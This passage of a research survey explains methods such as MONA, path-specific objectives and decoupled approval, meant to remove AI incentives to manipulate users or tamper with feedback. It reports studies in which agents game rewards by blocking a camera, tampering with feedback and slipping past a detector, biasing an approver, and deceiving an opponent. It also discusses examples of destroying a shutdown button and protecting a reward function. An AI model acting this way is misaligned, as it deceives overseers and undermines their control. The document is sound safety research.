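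Filan also raised an objection that the researcher Richard Ngo had made in 2020. An overseer has to predict where a step leads in order to judge it, and may be wrong. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and its first paragraph sets up a work of propaganda in favour of AI. An overseer who expects the book to sell well might approve of the paragraph without recognising the propaganda. Training would then reward the start of a harmful long-term plan, even with a horizon of one step. The objection seems right, because MONA restricts an agent to plans that appeal to its overseer, so the agent is only as safe as the overseer's judgement. Ordinary training, however, can reward the propaganda for its sales even if the overseer would have rejected it.

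How much MONA helps also depends on what counts as a step. If the whole task is one step, a coding agent still has an incentive to edit the tests. If each command is a step, the agent is rewarded for the edit only according to the overseer's judgment of it, not because the tests later pass. But the overseer then has to judge every command. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, provided they are too small for the agent to do serious damage in one.

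### Where the approval comes from

The method's safety also depends on not basing approval on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan experiment by basing approval on what a fixed, untrained copy of the model decided after reading each summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to favour Welsh applicants, and the cheating returned. A prediction market could fail in the same way. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

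Approval that depends less on outcomes can work even when it is imprecise. When the researchers added random errors to the approval in Camera Dropbox, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but they could still find a horizon at which it did the task well without blocking the camera.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the calculated approval with a learned one. One model estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to belong to cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two. The first two rows of the table come from data the original team released, so they confirm the published contrast without repeating the training.

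| Training | Blocks the camera and cheats | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, calculated approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row isn't good evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Heath also ran most settings only once. The learned approval relied on a model trained to recognise cheating, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't need to know what cheating looks like. A stronger test would involve training the agent for much longer, with approval from an overseer who had never seen the camera trick.

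Heath suggests applying MONA to recommender systems, where the difficulty is finding approval that reflects what is good for users rather than what engages them. An overseer who expected clickbait to lose the site its readers' trust could mark it down immediately, which would correct the main weakness of a one-step horizon. Users themselves would be poor overseers. A feed trained on their approval would gain nothing from changing them to earn better ratings later, but if they changed for some other reason, their approval would change too.

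## Ignoring reward gained through protected variables

MONA gives an agent no credit for the later effects of its actions unless an overseer foresees them. A narrower approach lets the agent plan far ahead and withholds credit only for reward it gains by changing protected variables, such as a user's opinions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar et al., 2022) described a general version of this approach three years before MONA. A news feed trained this way could still plan a ten-part series, because readers who enjoy the first part come back for the rest, but it would gain nothing from changing readers' opinions to make them easier to please.

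### Which variables need protecting

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world delicate if it is subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (deliberate influence on it can easily do harm). Political views are subtle because people may think it wrong for a company to rank them at all. In other cases a ranking exists, but designers can't describe it accurately or can't enforce it. For instance, if an agent can rewrite the program that computes its reward, the new program need not punish the agent for rewriting it. The law can also rule out a reward. For example, a trading system that deliberately moves a share price may be committing market manipulation. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, much as people ask judges to apply the law without regard to political consequences.

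Removing an agent's incentive to alter a delicate variable protects the variable only if it is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to the difference between safety and security in computing. Making people type out a command in full before it deletes their files prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, whereas a secret password helps against both. Their method suits variables that are safe from accidents but not from attack. The program that computes a reward may be such a variable, because an agent with no reason to alter it is unlikely to do so by chance. It is much less obvious that people's tastes are safe from accidental change.

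### Scoring an action as if nobody had changed

In the earlier recommender example, balanced posts got 40 clicks from a moderate user and partisan posts got 60, but the partisan posts would have got only 30 if the user had stayed moderate. To train this system on a path-specific objective, the designer first chooses a default action, here showing balanced posts. The designer then estimates how the delicate variable, the user's opinions, would develop after that default, and finds that the user would stay moderate. Finally, the designer scores every action as if the user had stayed moderate, while counting the action's other effects as usual. Partisan posts now score 30 and balanced posts 40, so the system learns to show balanced posts.

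Write Z for the delicate variables, a for the action, ā for the default and π for the policy that the agent expects to follow afterwards. The score is

$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\,\big],$$

which is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a but Z develops as it would have after ā. This is a nested counterfactual of the kind that defines a control incentive. In the causal diagram, the substitution deletes every arrow that carries the action's influence into Z. No path then runs from the action through Z to the reward, so the agent has no control incentive on Z. The arrows remain in the real world, where the agent's actions can still change Z as a side effect.

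For the bedside monitor, the delicate variable is whether the person is awake. If we score an hour as if the person slept through it, leaving the alarm off earns 42.0 points and sounding it earns 41.3, because sounding it loses the monitor one minute's points and doesn't make its predictions easier. Sounding the alarm would also earn 0.7 points less over a whole night, so the designer doesn't need to shorten the horizon.

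Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the substitute values:

| Substitute | How the designer gets it | For the sleeper | When it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | Simulate what would happen under a policy the designer trusts | Simulate the night with the alarm disabled | The designer can simulate the whole system well |
| Baseline state | Apply a rule for how the variable usually changes | Use the usual chance of waking in each minute | The designer knows how the variable develops naturally |
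| Fixed state | Hold the variable at its present value | Assume the person stays asleep | The variable would change little anyway |

They consider the baseline policy the most principled choice and the other two useful shortcuts. The fixed state can make an agent less useful. For example, a monitor that also ran the coffee machine would never start it before the person woke, because it would be scored as if the person stayed asleep.

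The substitute must not depend on the action the agent is choosing, or the incentive would return. It also must not depend on the policy being trained, because the usual proofs that learning converges would no longer apply. Jessica Taylor's post *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), which formalised an idea of Chris Olah's, gives an example of how strange the results can otherwise be. An AI earns points for making paperclips if nobody presses its shutdown button, and for shutting down if somebody does. It can shut down immediately, it can make ten paperclips and have someone press the button, or it can destroy the button and make nine paperclips.

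Suppose the AI ignores its influence on the button and treats the probability q of a press under its own policy as fixed. Shutting down is then worth 10q, making ten paperclips is worth 10(1 − q), and destroying the button is worth 9(1 − q). If the AI always made ten paperclips, q would be 1 and shutting down would look better, but if it always shut down, q would be 0 and making paperclips would look better. The only consistent policy is to choose each with probability 1/2. As intended, the AI has no incentive to destroy the button, but it shuts down half the time for no good reason.

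### Pushing someone into the river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person stands in the way, and the agent can push that person into the river. The person's position is the delicate variable, and a fixed state is the substitute.

The score for pushing the person is therefore calculated as if they were still on the path. The short route stays blocked in that calculation, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long route. If the person has already fallen into the river, the calculation holds that state fixed instead, and the agent takes the short route. The researchers also tested an agent that acted at random a tenth of the time and so sometimes pushed the person by accident.

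| Agent | Behaviour | Expected reward | Expected reward less 11 for a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes the person, then takes the short route | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long route | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random errors | Takes the long route, or the short one after an accidental push | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last column scores each agent with a penalty for pushing, as a designer who objected to pushing would. None of the agents trained on this penalty. In a case this simple, the designer could add it to the reward, but the method is meant for variables where nobody knows what the penalty should be. The path-specific agent's low reward in the third column is deliberate, because that reward leaves out something the designer cares about.

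The example also shows that an agent with no incentive to cause harm can still cause it. In the published payoffs, a wasted step carries no penalty, so pushing the person and then taking the long route would also score 1. An agent that chose to push would find the person in the river at the next step, treat that as given and take the short route. A small penalty for delay would prevent this by making it strictly better to take the long route without pushing. The agent also has no reason to warn somebody who is about to fall in, or to help them out.

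### The news simulation again

Farquhar and colleagues then returned to Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where users grow more interested in whatever the site shows them. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a site may fairly build loyalty through good service. The recommenders still learned from clicks as usual. The researchers changed only the score that population-based training used to choose which recommenders to copy, calculating it with substitute interests.

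The three substitutes were a baseline policy that showed articles at random, a baseline state in which each user's favourite topic grew slightly more popular at every step, and a fixed state that used everyone's original interests. Across 100 random seeds, each slowed the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary population-based training, with comparable accuracy. The baseline policy did marginally better than the other two. All three added less than 15% to the training time.

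But interests still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the site picked articles at random. A more accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, which in this simulation narrows their interests even if the recommender has no incentive to narrow them. Interests are an unstable variable, so removing the incentive did not make the system safe. Removing it did slow the drift, so the incentive caused some of the drift, and the rest came from accurate predictions.

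As the researchers intended, none of the substitutes appreciably changed how fast the mix of users shifted. But because this version of the objective leaves loyalty unprotected, it still rewards a site for raising its accuracy by losing readers who are hard to predict.

### Frozen models of the user

Several earlier proposals are versions of the same method. *Agent Incentives* suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Freezing that model amounts to using a fixed state, because the reward no longer depends on how the user's preferences change.

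But the model has to predict what the original user would click on. Suppose a developer trains it on weekly records of moderate users, some of whom saw partisan posts and became partisan during the week. The model will learn from these records that partisan posts get 60 clicks from moderates, and the recommender will show those posts. Freezing the model afterwards doesn't help. *Discovering Agents* (2022) similarly notes that if the model comes from past click data, its predictions depend on how people react to being influenced.

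*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) suggested training the model on data in which each user sees only one post. A commenter on *counterfactual control incentives* replied that this would leave far less data and could make recommendations much worse. The commenter also doubted that a platform could work out one person's original opinions from that person's clicks alone. It would have to pool many users' records, and it would then be hard to distinguish opinions before influence from opinions after it.

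### Rating a different action from the one taken

Decoupled approval applies the idea to an agent that can interfere with its own feedback. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. Training uses the rating only to adjust the probability of the rated action.

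Suppose the supervisor rates honest work at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating reaches the agent. If the agent gets a rating for the action it took, tampering earns 10 and honest work earns 1. With decoupling, let p be the probability that the agent tampers. The expected ratings are

$$\text{honest work: } 1 + 10p, \qquad \text{tampering: } 0 + 10p.$$

Both receive the same extra points, so training favours honest work whatever the value of p. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, the baseline policy here is the agent's own policy, sampled a second time.

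Uesato and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional environment where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, so the agent can change its feedback by moving the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored and true feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
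| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent couldn't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that an agent disturbs the blocks by accident at a rate of about 6%. Most of the improvement came from switching to approval with a horizon of one step, and most of the rest came from decoupling. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time. Each result averages only two training runs. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, not from a human supervisor.

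The proof assumes that tampering changes the ratings of all actions equally. That covers an assistant that puts its user in a generous mood, but not one that changes which actions the user prefers. If conspiracy theories persuade Bob before he gives his rating, he will prefer seeing more of them to being left alone, so decoupling would not protect him. Uesato and colleagues accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, though they suspect weaker conditions might be enough.

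### Learning what to want without choosing the answer

Some agents learn their reward function while acting on it, for example by asking people what they should do. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares such an agent to a child who asks a parent which career to aim for. Being a banker is worth 10 and being a doctor is worth 1. If the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask.

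Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can shift the reward function it expects to end up with. Preventing this isn't quite enough. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other colour wins. Either way, the colour that has to win is equally likely to be white or black, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard, calling a process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change.

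This method uses a default policy. An agent told to maximise the reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is instead told to maximise what would have been written under the default policy, in which nobody switched the agent on.

They tested both kinds of agent in a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The ordinary agent never asked, because it valued the money at 5 (half of 10) while it remained undecided, and asking would have left it with a reward of at most 1. It took the money for an apparent 4.9 points, after a small penalty for the step, but scored −0.1 by the reward function its parents would have given. The counterfactual agent used the answer that the mother would have given under the default policy,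 went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

The drawback is that people can't easily correct such an agent later. Armstrong and colleagues say that any process humans can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance.

Context swapping is loosely related to these methods because it scores each learner in an environment that other learners have shaped. Farquhar and colleagues point out that learners return to the same copies of the environment after a fixed number of steps, so swapping weakens the incentive but does not remove it. In their rerun of the news simulation, swapping initially slowed learning and so reduced the drift in users' interests. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and users' interests drifted further than they did without swapping.

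### Effects that no experiment can measure

A company could estimate the effect of a new feed by giving it to a random half of its users, but such a trial generally can't estimate a path-specific effect over several steps. Suppose a post leads a user to follow a new account. The account gives the user more to click on, which the designer wants to count, and also changes the user's opinions, which the designer wants to ignore. The objective therefore depends on how much the user would click if they followed the account but their opinions developed as if they hadn't. A randomised trial can't measure this because no user is ever in that situation.

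A simulation can produce the number, because a programmer can replay the same user with the same random inputs and override the opinions, but the result is only as accurate as the simulation. For example, Carroll and colleagues' learned model of users was least accurate for the recommender that manipulated people most. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even a poor estimate removes the incentive, as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's action. A poor estimate can still make the agent worse at its job, and a correlated variable can bring the manipulation back, as Armstrong and Gorman's mace example showed.

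Designers also have to draw the causal diagram, measure the delicate variables at least partly, and decide which variables are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision. Choosing a trusted baseline policy raises the same dispute over what counts as normal development as with Bob and Diana.

### Losing helpful influence as well

The method withholds credit for good influence as well as bad. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested it in two simple games. In one, the agent is an army that is strong 90% of the time. It chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent decides whether to attack. An ordinary agent defends even when it is weak, so the opponent wrongly believes it is strong. Training the agent without credit for its influence on the opponent made it honest, because it then did best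 by defending when strong and retreating when weak.

In the other game, an adviser sees a hidden number and sends a signal to a player who has to bet on it. The adviser usually gains when the player is right, but a tenth of the time it gains more from a particular wrong bet. The adviser can earn points only by influencing the player, so the path-specific version learned nothing. The researchers' alternative checked each new policy for deception, rejected only the deceptive ones, and learned to give honest advice. The check tested every possible situation, which is feasible only in tiny games. A tutor would also learn nothing if its designers protected all its pupils' beliefs, since its job is to change them.

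An agent trained this way is also indifferent to whether people change, so unlike a feed penalised for drift, it has no reason to keep a user's opinions fixed. Small differences in design can give an agent a reason to prevent change. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies agents that judge future outcomes by their present reward function, an approach that Farquhar and colleagues also count as using a fixed state. Such an agent can gain by protecting its present reward function if it takes into account that it will later follow whatever reward function it has then. In the paper's example, this agent avoids its user and keeps gathering rocks.

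### Chatbots

A brief search found no language models trained on path-specific objectives in 2025 and 2026. However, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model which learns one person's preferences could gradually shift them in commercially or politically valuable directions. Researchers have also applied causal methods to the reward models that score chatbots' replies, but for other purposes. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) uses them because users who want different things also write different prompts, which can mislead a reward model about what each group prefers.

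A developer could approximate a fixed state by building a model of each user before a conversation and having that model rate the replies. The chatbot would then gain nothing from winning the user over, but it would also get no credit for changing the user's mind with good evidence. If someone began the conversation believing a conspiracy theory, the frozen model might mark down every accurate correction, even if the real user was later grateful for it.
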